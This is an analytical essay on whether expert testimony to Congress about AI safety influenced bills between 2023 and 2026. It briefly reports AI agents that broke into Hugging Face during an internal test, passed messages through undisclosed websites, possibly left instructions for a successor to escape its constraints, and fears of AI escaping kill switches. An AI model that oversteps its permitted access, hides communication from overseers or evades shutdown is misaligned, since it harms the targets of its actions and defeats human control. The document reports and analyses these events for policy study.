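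House committees invited more officials and researchers to hearings that weren't about a particular bill, and more unions, trade associations and membership groups to hearings that were. Ban and colleagues interpret this as a shift from learning about a subject to finding out who will support or oppose a proposal. The Senate's early AI hearings fit this pattern, since Blumenthal called scientists and former employees before he had a finished bill. But by July 2023 he already wanted a new agency, so a hearing without a bill doesn't prove that the senator holding it is undecided.

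Committees also call different witnesses when the president and the House majority come from different parties. In those periods, the share of witnesses who were officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, about a fifth of its usual level. Democrats will control Congress under a Republican president from January 2027. If the pattern holds, AI researchers should get more invitations, though these data don't show which researchers committees will choose or whether members will listen.

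Congress once had its own experts on new technology, at the Office of Technology Assessment. After House Republicans eliminated its funding in 1995, the two House committees that had relied most on the office cut their share of research witnesses by at least 24% compared with other committees. One likely reason is that committees need knowledgeable staff to find the right outside experts. An AI safety group or a lab that offers a witness may therefore have more influence over who testifies than it would if Congress had more expertise of its own.

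Dye's newer paper, *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, helps explain why professors were prominent in 2023. It measures how far the summaries of hearings from 1969 to 2021 differed from those of earlier hearings on the same topic. Academics made up a larger share of witnesses when an issue was new, and think tanks and government agencies took their place as it matured. Dye's explanation is that universities reward original work even if no politician has asked for it, whereas donors and political superiors expect other experts to be useful soon. Two of the three witnesses in July 2023 were professors, compared with one of five in September 2026. Two panels are far too few to confirm the theory, but Russell had spent years working on how to control AI before senators asked him about it.

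### What members do with their time

Some members choose to use their few minutes to make speeches. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park scored about a million statements by members at 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. She paid 169 trained online workers to compare pairs of paragraphs and pick the one that sounded more like grandstanding, which she defined as taking positions, praising or attacking someone, or asking questions meant to embarrass a witness. Machine-learning models trained on those choices then scored the remaining statements from 0 to 100. On paragraphs not used in training, the models' scores correlated at 0.70 with the human scores.

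The same member grandstanded more when in the minority, by 0.6 points under divided government and by 1.3 points when the other party held both the House and the White House. The larger difference is about a third of the typical variation in one member's score over time. Park argues that members who cannot pass laws have more to gain from speeches.

House Democrats were in that position in 2026. Park also found that chairs grandstanded less than other members, but Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, attacked OpenAI as readily as anyone there. Park's finding is an average across the House and does not predict how one senator will behave.

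Grandstanding also depends on what a hearing is about. Lewallen, Park and Theriault found that hearings about a problem scored about 0.65 points higher for grandstanding than hearings about a proposed solution, and about 1.4 points higher than hearings on how a policy was working. Science and technology hearings had the lowest average score of any subject. The hearing on rogue agents was mainly about a problem, which encourages grandstanding, but its subject was science and technology, which discourages it.

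Speeches may help members of Congress at elections. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) links each extra point on the grandstanding score to about 0.07 percentage points more of the vote at the next election. Success at passing legislation had no clear link to vote share but was associated with larger contributions from political action committees. Park describes these results as correlations, since a member's other circumstances may have changed at the same time. They still suggest that a senator could gain from a dramatic AI hearing even if no bill followed.

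Researchers who testify may be especially likely to face speeches from members. *Scientists in Congress*, a recent conference paper by Ban, Park and You, reports that members of both parties grandstand more when questioning witnesses from universities and think tanks, especially on issues that divide the parties. Republicans did so more than Democrats. AI safety did not divide the parties neatly in 2023, when Blumenthal and Hawley worked together, but witnesses could expect more grandstanding if the issue became more partisan.

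A hostile exchange can still be informative. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande asked congressional staff to judge separately how confrontational and how informative exchanges at oversight hearings were. Members of the president's party were less confrontational, but they drew out neither more nor less information. For example, Hawley's questions to Amodei about Google in July 2023 were unfriendly, but they put some of the terms of Google's investment on record.

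### How testimony could reach a law

Committee members often seem unmoved by what witnesses tell them. *Information and Congressional Hearings* (Diermeier and Feddersen, 1998) uses a mathematical model to show how a hearing could still be useful, because the rest of the chamber may learn from it.

Suppose a committee wants strict AI rules whatever the evidence. Other members of Congress know this and discount its recommendations. But a hearing takes time and effort, and the committee can't fully control what witnesses reveal, so it would be less willing to hold one if it expected the evidence to hurt its case. Other members can therefore learn something from the decision to hold the hearing, as well as from the testimony.

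In July 2023 Blumenthal already agreed with most of what the witnesses wanted, so they had little to persuade him of. Under this model, they could still have informed senators outside his subcommittee. But the model shows only that this is possible, and it assumes that holding a hearing is a burden for members. If hearings win them votes, as Park's results suggest they might, the decision to hold one is a weaker signal.

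Expert advice is also more useful to Congress on some subjects than on others. Esterling (2004), in *The Political Economy of Expertise*, argues that interest groups can help Congress by pressing it to assess research and choose policies that are likely to succeed. He compares emissions trading, where Environmental Protection Agency experiments built confidence, with school choice and health maintenance organizations, where the evidence was more ambiguous. By analogy, witnesses should find it easier to win support for government testing of AI models, which agencies have already tried on a voluntary basis, than for Kokotajlo's limit on computing power for AI research, which nobody has tried. This extrapolates from three older policies, and it might fail if an accident made members more willing to experiment.

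The most direct attempt to trace testimony into law is *From Debate to Statute* (Bosley, Esterling and Park, 2026), which uses a language model to compare a bill before and after a hearing and match each change with relevant statements. For each change, the model rates from 0 to 3 how early a witness raised the point, how much the witness added and how closely the new text corresponds to the testimony. It also classifies the route of influence, such as borrowed wording, a technical detail, or "problem framing", in which drafters adopt a witness's way of describing the problem.

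They tried the method on one nuclear waste bill and a September 2017 hearing. Testimony corresponded mainly with technical rather than symbolic changes, and more often through how the problem was framed than through borrowed wording. The three researchers call this a proof of concept and say that people still need to validate the model's ratings. Even an accurate rating shows only that testimony and text match, which could have a common cause. Still, the result suggests that a witness may influence a bill that contains none of the witness's words.

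### Four tests, and a trap

Four tests can help to separate influence from coincidence:

- The request was new to Congress. If members were already proposing it, the witness at most added support.
- Action followed soon. A bill introduced years later has had time to acquire many other causes.
- A bill or its sponsor repeats the witness's words or cites the hearing.
- No other cause, such as an accident, an election or pressure from industry, explains the action better.

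A request can pass some of these tests even if the witness had little influence on the outcome. Russell and Bengio asked for licensing in July 2023, and Blumenthal and Hawley included it in the framework they proposed less than two months later. The request passes on timing and wording. But Altman had asked for licenses in May, and Blumenthal endorsed the idea before Russell or Bengio testified. The request therefore fails on novelty, and this earlier support better explains why the framework included licensing.

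The tests can also miss real influence. Congress may take years to put a useful idea into a bill, and staff may borrow an argument without crediting anyone. Passing all four tests is strong evidence that testimony mattered, but testimony that fails one, especially the test of timing or wording, may still have mattered.

Witnesses' influence on the agenda is hard to judge, mainly because chairs invite people who support what they already plan to do. When a bill matches the testimony, the witnesses appear to have inspired it, even though the chair's plan produced both the witness list and the bill. Ban and colleagues note that the chair has the final say over most invitations. *Reclaiming the congressional hearing* goes further, arguing that hearings serve "one overarching purpose", which is to advance the majority party's goals.

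That is too sweeping, because chosen witnesses don't always cooperate. In 2024 Toner declined Hawley's invitation to accuse Altman of misleading the Senate. The best evidence of influence would be a chair who adopted something the original plan left out, or a skeptic who explained on the record what changed their mind. A panel with no skeptical witnesses, like the one in July 2023, makes both harder to find. LegBranch's *Evaluating Congress's information processing capacity* reports that hearings devoted to one position have become less common in science and technology, so one-sided panels are not inevitable.

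### The order of events in autumn 2026

The events around the July break-in at Hugging Face are a good case for these tests because their dates are clear.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; the company says so ten days later | Incident |
| 10 August | House Democrats ask for hearings with AI chief executives and send written questions to companies | Letters |
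| 8 September | Jacob Coxon says he has resigned from Anthropic and warns of human extinction | Post on X |
| 9–11 September | Dozens of members call for action | Posts and interviews |
| 16 September | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra are due to brief senators | Private briefing |
| 29 September | Hawley announces a liability bill | Legislation |
| 30 September | Five witnesses testify about rogue AI agents | Public hearing |

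The August letter to Speaker Mike Johnson opened the campaign for testimony. Its signatories wrote that Congress had "completely failed to respond to the threats posed by AI development". According to Stanciuc, they wanted chief executives to explain under oath what had caused the recent security incidents and whether negligence had contributed, and they wanted to discuss what rules would prevent further incidents. They also asked for independent experts. One written question to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

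Johnson and the Republican committee chairs controlled the schedule. Altman had met Johnson in June, when he was asking Congress to pay for AI testing rather than require government approval of models. Johnson called the meeting "very good, productive" and described a light-touch framework. The Democrats' demand therefore shows what the minority wanted, but it didn't put the matter on the House's agenda. The lack of a House hearing that month also doesn't show that members weren't interested.

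Coxon's warning got a much larger response. Solender reported that members had put forward a wide range of ideas within three days. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to stop an AI system. Bernie Sanders said he and Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Lieu had also suggested privately to House Democratic leaders. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

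Some of these ideas were older than the warning. Lieu already had his bill, and the legislation Ted Cruz pointed to on television was also under way before Coxon resigned. The political scientist Jonathan Lewallen and his co-authors describe policy as partly a matter of "solutions in search of a problem", which fits this week well. Coxon gave members who already had a policy an occasion to promote it.

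Congress had also heard his central claim before. Toner had described insiders' fears of extinction to Blumenthal's subcommittee almost exactly two years earlier and won few firm commitments. A very similar account of what AI developers believe had a far greater effect as a social media post in 2026 than as Senate testimony in 2024.

Several things had changed. AI agents had attacked a real company, and Coxon had given up his job and equity. He also named a date within a few years and used blunter words than Toner had. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) connects the alarm to the rogue agents and earlier resignations as well as to Coxon. According to Stan, six research groups also reported that same week that the agents had used at least ten more undisclosed websites to pass messages.

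So Coxon is probably why so many members spoke up when they did, and the July incident is part of why they were ready to take him seriously. Testimony in 2023 and 2024 may also have prepared them. None of the members mentions an earlier hearing in the statements that Solender and Reuters report, but people rarely name everything that shaped their opinions, especially in a short post.

Despite public alarm, the House's agenda changed little that week. Solender described Congress as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage. The House had four working days left before the election, and Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centers. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to support a select committee, which some members disliked because it might intrude on their own committees. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction.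 Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027, if they won.

Sanders said the experts at his briefing would discuss the July break-in and the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". News of the briefing came out on 9 September, a day after Coxon's post. The three speakers had an hour. Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks, Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, and Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. An hour with Cotra could have informed senators as much as a hearing would, since nobody had to perform for cameras, but it was unlikely to leave a record that others could use.

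Because the public hearing came last, it can't have caused the letters, the surge of proposals, the briefing or Hawley's announcement of a liability bill the day before. Judging by the dates, the incident is most likely to have put rogue AI in front of Congress, with Coxon the next most likely. The hearing could still have informed the senators who attended, changed the details of a bill or created a record. Hawley might also have scheduled it partly to build support for legislation he had already chosen, which would be an ordinary use of a hearing and a clear case of the trap.

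In 2026 most of the alarm came before the testimony, which makes it less plausible that experts testify, members become alarmed and legislation follows, as the common account has it. But one case cannot settle how testimony works in general. The July incident, Coxon's resignation and an approaching election all pushed in the same direction within four months, so their effects can't be separated.

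### Why a record can matter without a law

The best case for building a record starts from that same order of events. Nobody can choose when an incident like the one in July will happen, and members want answers within days of one. Dye points out that expertise takes years to develop, so experts have to start working on a subject before politicians ask about it. The same is true of policy proposals. Congress had far more to draw on in September 2026 because witnesses had spent three years explaining and answering questions about licensing, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Members who wanted to act could start from the witnesses' written testimony.

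Senators can also use a record to hold people to what they said. In 2024 Hawley used Altman's testimony from the year before to question Toner, and senators learned more from this than they could have from either witness's statement alone. When Altman opposed government approval in 2025, it was striking mainly because he had asked for a licensing agency under questioning two years earlier.

Open letters, essays and posts on X also leave a record, and Coxon reached more members with a post than most witnesses do with a statement. But he chose what to write, and nobody could make him answer follow-up questions. At a hearing, members who disagree with a witness can ask questions, which the witness sometimes answers under oath, and the committee keeps the answers with the statement. This advantage is smaller when members use their time for speeches or when the most important witness stays away,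 as Altman did in September.

This argument can excuse almost any hearing, because any transcript might be useful one day. A witness can always claim to have built a record, even if Congress did not act on their requests. A hearing can even substitute for action, because it lets members show concern without voting. Records also go out of date. Amodei's 2023 description of what models could do in biology is of little use for writing a test in 2027.

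The claim is much more convincing when someone can show who later used the testimony and how, as with Hawley's use of Altman's statement. Democratic chairs could provide more examples from January 2027. If one of them reads Painter's account of the July agents to an OpenAI executive and asks which parts the company disputes, the September hearing will have helped Congress in a way that an unrecorded briefing could not.

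## What became of the requests in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the witnesses' main requests on AI safety. By mid-September members had introduced dozens of bills that would regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Some had little to do with the hearings, such as Senator Klobuchar's bill on collusion through pricing algorithms and Senator Hawley's bill to separate American AI from China, both of which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists among restrictions on developers. A smaller group of bills took up what the witnesses had asked for, though often in a weaker form.

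All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the bill and start over.

### From licensing to testing

On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley released their Bipartisan Framework for a U.S. AI Act, an outline for legislation rather than a bill. CSET lists five pillars, the first of which is a licensing system under an independent oversight body. The others cover legal accountability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. According to the framework's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, licensed developers would have had to manage their risks and submit to audits.

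Altman proposed licensing in May 2023. CSET also links the idea to its own executive director, who told the House Science Committee in June that the country might need a new agency "to license AI software". Blumenthal had publicly endorsed licensing by July, so Russell and Bengio supported a plan he already had. Altman is the witness most likely to have influenced that plan.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. He and Hawley introduced a much narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. It would give the secretary of energy 90 days to set up a program to test AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only very large models. Developers would have to take part and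 hand over what the secretary requested, which could include code, training data and the trained model. A company that broke these rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

The bill does not require a license, although licensing was the first pillar of the 2023 framework. Instead, the secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which would have to recommend "licensing requirements" along with standards and certification procedures.

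The bill would also let a company release a model that did badly on the tests, as long as the company took part and did not withhold information. Amodei had asked in 2023 for a ban on releasing models that fail. The sponsors say they want to base later rules on "empirical testing". Testing first is sensible if there is enough time, but Congress would then need to pass a second law, and labs now release new models every few months.

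The bill also defines deployment as giving people access to a system outside the developer's custody. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the ban on deployment would not have stopped them. The duty to participate starts earlier, when a developer takes steps to begin training, and the Energy Department could have used it to ask about the test.

Parts of the bill resemble the testimony. The department would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and scheming, and its plan would have to cover whether systems can replicate themselves. Bengio, Russell and Altman had all raised this possibility in 2023. But the list of incidents also includes a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", a concern Hawley raised himself at the July hearing. The witnesses seem to have influenced the bill's description of the danger more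 than its proposed response.

Altman reversed his position on licensing in May 2025, four months before the senators introduced their bill. His reversal and the election of a Republican president who opposed regulation may each have made a license harder to propose.

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, disliked testing regimes. A year later the bill had not reached the floor. In September 2026 the sponsors wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The sponsors argued that break-ins by rogue agents "have removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. They sent the letter two weeks before the hearing on rogue agents, so the break-ins explain the renewed push better than the testimony does.

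Describing the bill, Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### Safety plans and a kill switch

The broadest House bill, the Frontier Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, including information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". It would also write some existing federal programs into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). In exchange, it would bar states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years.

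Helen Toner asked the Senate for transparency rules in 2024, and Logan Graham of Anthropic asked the House for disclosure standards in December 2025. The bill matches both requests fairly well. However, labs had already published such frameworks voluntarily, and California had made them compulsory in 2025, so the drafters could have got the idea without the testimony.

The bill drew criticism soon after its sponsors released a draft in June 2026. A safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat also undercut it. Trahan said in September that the bill should "just be the start". She wanted the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety in public, and did not want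 that work "buried inside the national security apparatus". The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes close to what she objected to, because its tests would be classified.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed that powerful models have a kill switch and that the Department of Homeland Security be able to order a company to shut a model down. Russell had asked for a compulsory shutdown mechanism in July 2023, and Bengio later proposed an off-switch that a regulator could trigger. At a hearing in June 2025, Moran asked Mark Beall and Anthropic's Jack Clark about AI that does AI research. Their testimony may have informed his proposal, but neither had made a kill switch a main request.

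A switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. According to Gioino, Kokotajlo told the New York City Council in October that OpenAI had taken days to find out what its agents were doing.

### Whistleblower protection

In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with five other senators. Obernolte and Lieu introduced a version in the House. The bill would bar companies from retaliating against workers who report AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal the technology, or a failure to deal with a serious danger to the public. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if the department took too long. Companies could not make employees sign these rights away.

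These provisions closely match the problems insiders had described in September 2024. Toner had said that many worrying practices were legal, so existing law might not protect people who reported them. William Saunders had described weak security and restrictive exit agreements at OpenAI. Three of the six Senate sponsors (Hawley, Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn) had questioned those witnesses eight months earlier.

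Grassley had worked on whistleblower protection for decades, and he had written to Altman about OpenAI's agreements the month before the hearing. Former employees had also made the main argument in their open letter that June. Insiders very probably influenced the bill, but much of their influence came through the letter, complaints to regulators and the press. At the hearing, senators heard detailed accounts from insiders and could question them. The hearing is more likely to have mattered here than on any of the other requests.

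Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill by December 2026. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, House Democrats could only send the company questions and ask for promises. Under the bill, the researchers could have asked the Labor Department to examine OpenAI's reasons, but they might not have won. The bill protects reports to the government, to Congress and to people with authority inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, and Tomek Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. Congress may need to extend the protection to reports made to such evaluators if it wants them to get candid information.

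### Liability

Proposals to hold AI companies liable also came as much from senators as from witnesses. At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal suggested a right to sue. Russell separately favored liability for companies that release models openly. That September, the framework from the two leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee included a private right to sue over privacy violations and other harms. It would also have made clear that AI companies cannot use Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

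In September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would instead treat AI systems as products. It would let people sue a developer for a defective design or a failure to warn, much as they can sue a carmaker.

A year later, on 29 September 2026, Hawley announced a bill about AI agents. Roll Call reports that it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit a crime. Paul Ohm testified the next day. His proposals differed from the chair's plan, as he wanted strict liability for the gravest harms and a new right to sue over attacks by agents.

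The announcement suggests that the bill was already planned. Hawley could still change it after hearing Ohm, and if he adds strict liability for damage to critical infrastructure, Ohm could reasonably claim to have influenced it.

In October, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The September hearing may have prompted the draft, but members had been proposing AI liability for three years.

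### Slowing or pausing development

No witness in July 2023 made a general pause one of their main requests, though Bengio suggested bans on certain kinds of AI. In September 2026, Kokotajlo made the first detailed request to slow the labs. He proposed cutting the share of computing power they use for AI research to perhaps 10%.

About three weeks before Kokotajlo testified, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, so his testimony cannot have caused their plan. Sanders kept pressing for both measures after the election and declared a national emergency over AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. The proposal had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies should slow down if they wanted to, but that "we cannot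 have a moratorium" because the country would lose its edge over China.

Johnson's position relies on companies slowing down voluntarily while they compete. In mid-September, several AI company leaders called for a slower pace, and AI-related stocks fell around the world. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to a rival, which is a good reason to want a rule that applies to every company. Johnson could reply that an American rule would not apply to Chinese labs.

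A narrower idea gained support in November. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, proposing that the next majority leader "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning AI that improves itself or builds better successors. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat and one of the two candidates, replied with a plan that included a prohibition. He was concerned with self-improvement that could let AI agents escape kill switches and other controls, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

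This idea is closer to Kokotajlo's testimony than the Sanders-Casar proposal is, and it came seven weeks after he testified. It is one of the few ideas from this period that the September hearing could have influenced, judging by the timing. But other people were giving the same warning. Jacob Coxon had told New York's council that he had been trying to "automate" his own job at Anthropic, and Moran had asked about the subject in 2025. Neither Hickenlooper nor Van Hollen is among the senators reported to have questioned Kokotajlo.

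A ban would also need to define carefully what it prohibits. If it covered any AI contribution to the next model, it would stop work that is already routine at the labs. If it covered only fully automated research, it might apply too late, since human involvement could shrink to formal approval before then.

### The Senate's duty of care

The bill with the best chance in 2026 came from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, with Cruz and Klobuchar. It built on a bill about AI innovation and accountability that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress. It would add a duty of care, requiring AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. On 11 September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators were debating how to make companies responsible for designing safe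 products.

Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reposted Reuters story, gives the fullest account of the draft:

- The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.
- The government could seek to block the release of a model that it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge this in federal court.
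- States could not enforce their own laws on some of the risks that AI models pose.

If this lets the government block a release, it goes further than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which lets a developer release a model that tests badly. It also comes closer to what Amodei and Russell asked for in 2023, which was that developers satisfy the government about a model's safety before releasing it. But officials would have to act first, whereas Russell wanted that burden on the developer.

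The negotiators had not settled what "reasonable" would mean. If courts judged a lab by what other labs usually do, the whole industry could take the same serious risk without breaking the law. If courts instead applied a stricter standard and considered whether known precautions could have prevented the harm, companies might have to change their practices.

The draft is only weakly linked to particular testimony. Thune had been working on it since before the July break-in, and none of the main requests at the hearings included the phrase "duty of care". Klobuchar had questioned witnesses in both July 2023 and September 2024, so she may have brought ideas from those hearings into the talks. In her statement about the bill, she emphasized requiring developers to work with government experts to test models, much as Amodei had proposed.

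Progress stalled quickly. On 10 September, Gold reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, she reported renewed disagreements over how far it should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). By the following Tuesday, Thune was wondering aloud whether it would get "any traction". After the election, Senate Democrats were still debating how to establish guardrails in the next Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

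### What stood in the way

Leaders in both chambers decide what gets a vote, and in September 2026 none of them was ready to schedule one. Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after Election Day. In the Senate, most legislation needs 60 votes, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, said he did not see a solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote". Thune, who controls the Senate's schedule, supported a bill but had no agreed text to bring to the floor. Several Senate Republicans said they did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that same Tuesday. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, likewise found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick way to do it.

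President Trump was also an obstacle. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Reuters took this to mean that he probably would not sign new rules. A likely veto also gives Republicans less reason to cast a difficult vote for a bill that may never become law.

Trump's point about existing law has some merit, since Ohm had described several ways courts could apply it to AI. But Ohm also thought Congress should amend the main hacking law.

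Other opponents accepted some regulation but wanted industry to take the lead. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected the word "hoax" and suggested that companies begin their own "Manhattan Project" on self-regulation, after which Congress could codify some of the results. The companies know their systems best, and a rule Congress writes in a hurry may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. But under this approach, companies would be setting the limits on their own products. Thune rejected Johnson's suggestion that guardrails would endanger the American lead, saying that Congress could address the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead".

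Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues instead in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that because any bill has to survive a veto, the new Congress has a reason to write light-touch rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. This is useful advice about what can pass before 2029, but a bill that Trump would sign may leave out most of what the witnesses considered necessary.

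Industry lobbying is harder to trace. OpenAI reported dozens of meetings with members and staff in the weeks before the September hearing, and two lobbyists were among the people who described the unreleased Senate draft to Reuters. These reports show that companies or groups with lobbyists had access, but not what they changed. The clearest account of industry pressure concerns the White House. Two senators cited press reports that lab executives objected to compulsory testing before the administration made it voluntary.

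Disagreement over whether federal law should preempt state law made compromise even harder. Companies dislike following different rules in different states, and a single national standard would be simpler, especially for small firms. It would also keep one large state from effectively setting rules for the country. Opponents of preemption fear that Congress would replace state protections with weaker ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

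Later proposals offered federal rules in return for limits on the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes this trade in the Senate draft. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed the trade if the federal standard was too weak. A safety advocate could therefore reasonably oppose a bill while supporting all of its safety provisions.

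### The election and Congress's own machinery

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. More than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. The question combined the two subjects, so voters angry about electricity bills may account for much of the result. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll with clearer evidence on regulation, in which 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI.

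The change matters most for the agenda, because Democratic chairs will choose the hearings and markups. Cantwell, who released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, where the Hawley-Blumenthal bill stalled. But the party will hold at most 56 Senate seats, by Hickenlooper's count. Even if every Democrat agreed, a bill would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take at least eleven Republicans to reach 67 votes, if all senators voted, and a two-thirds majority in the House.

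Van Hollen made AI regulation a key part of his challenge to Chuck Schumer for the leadership of Senate Democrats (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks. He wanted compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers, both of which witnesses had requested. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an agenda that would be ready in January. By one outside count in late November, 16 senators publicly supported Schumer, six supported Van Hollen, and about 31 had not taken a clear position.

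Several members wanted a new committee on AI. The day before the September hearing, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee, a panel that a chamber sets up for a particular subject (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper proposed one in November, with the resources to keep "a brighter, constant spotlight on AI". Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* for a similar panel to deal with the risks of automated AI research.

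These panels would bring expertise into one place. AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate, so witnesses now explain the same basics to several sets of members. But a new panel can delay action. Most joint committees cannot send bills to the floor, although the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could from 1946 until 1977. Without that power, an AI committee might hold good hearings while the existing committees kept control of the legislation. The resolution creating it would need to specify which bills it can handle and whether it can issue subpoenas.

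Van Hollen also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in 1995. The office would do more than a select committee to help members judge a forecast like Amodei's, because its staff could examine the evidence before and after a hearing.

None of these ideas was among the witnesses' main requests. Toner had asked Congress to make it easier for the government to hire technical experts, which would address part of the same problem. The proposals seem to have come mostly from members who had found the existing committees too slow.

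### States and New York City

Some of the requests became state law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects some whistleblowers. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also requires published safety plans and incident reports.

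These laws cover much of the transparency Toner requested, but neither creates a licensing system. California's legislators were already working on AI safety before the September 2024 hearing, and Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that year. Testimony to Congress probably had at most a minor influence on them.

The New York City Council considered a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin, at a hearing on 5 October 2026. All 51 members sat as one committee for the first time since 2022. Coxon came voluntarily, and the council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Hawley's subcommittee had invited Altman but not subpoenaed him, and he did not attend.

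Turner told the council that he had tried to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract that he said had no restrictions on killer robots or mass spying. He sent Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Turner said that Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, and that Google signed before the executives had finished their review. Congress could use its wider subpoena power to request the documents from Google.

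The table shows where each request stood in early December 2026. The link between a request and a bill would be strong if the request was new, the bill followed soon after and used its substance, and no other cause explained the bill better.

| Request | Early testimony | Bill or proposal | Status | Link to testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with licensing | Altman, May 2023 | Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023; recommendations on licensing in their 2025 bill | Framework not enacted; 2025 bill stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee | Moderate for Altman; weak for Russell and Bengio |
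| Compulsory testing | Marcus, May 2023; Amodei, July 2023 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee | Moderate on how the bill describes the risks; weak on its method |
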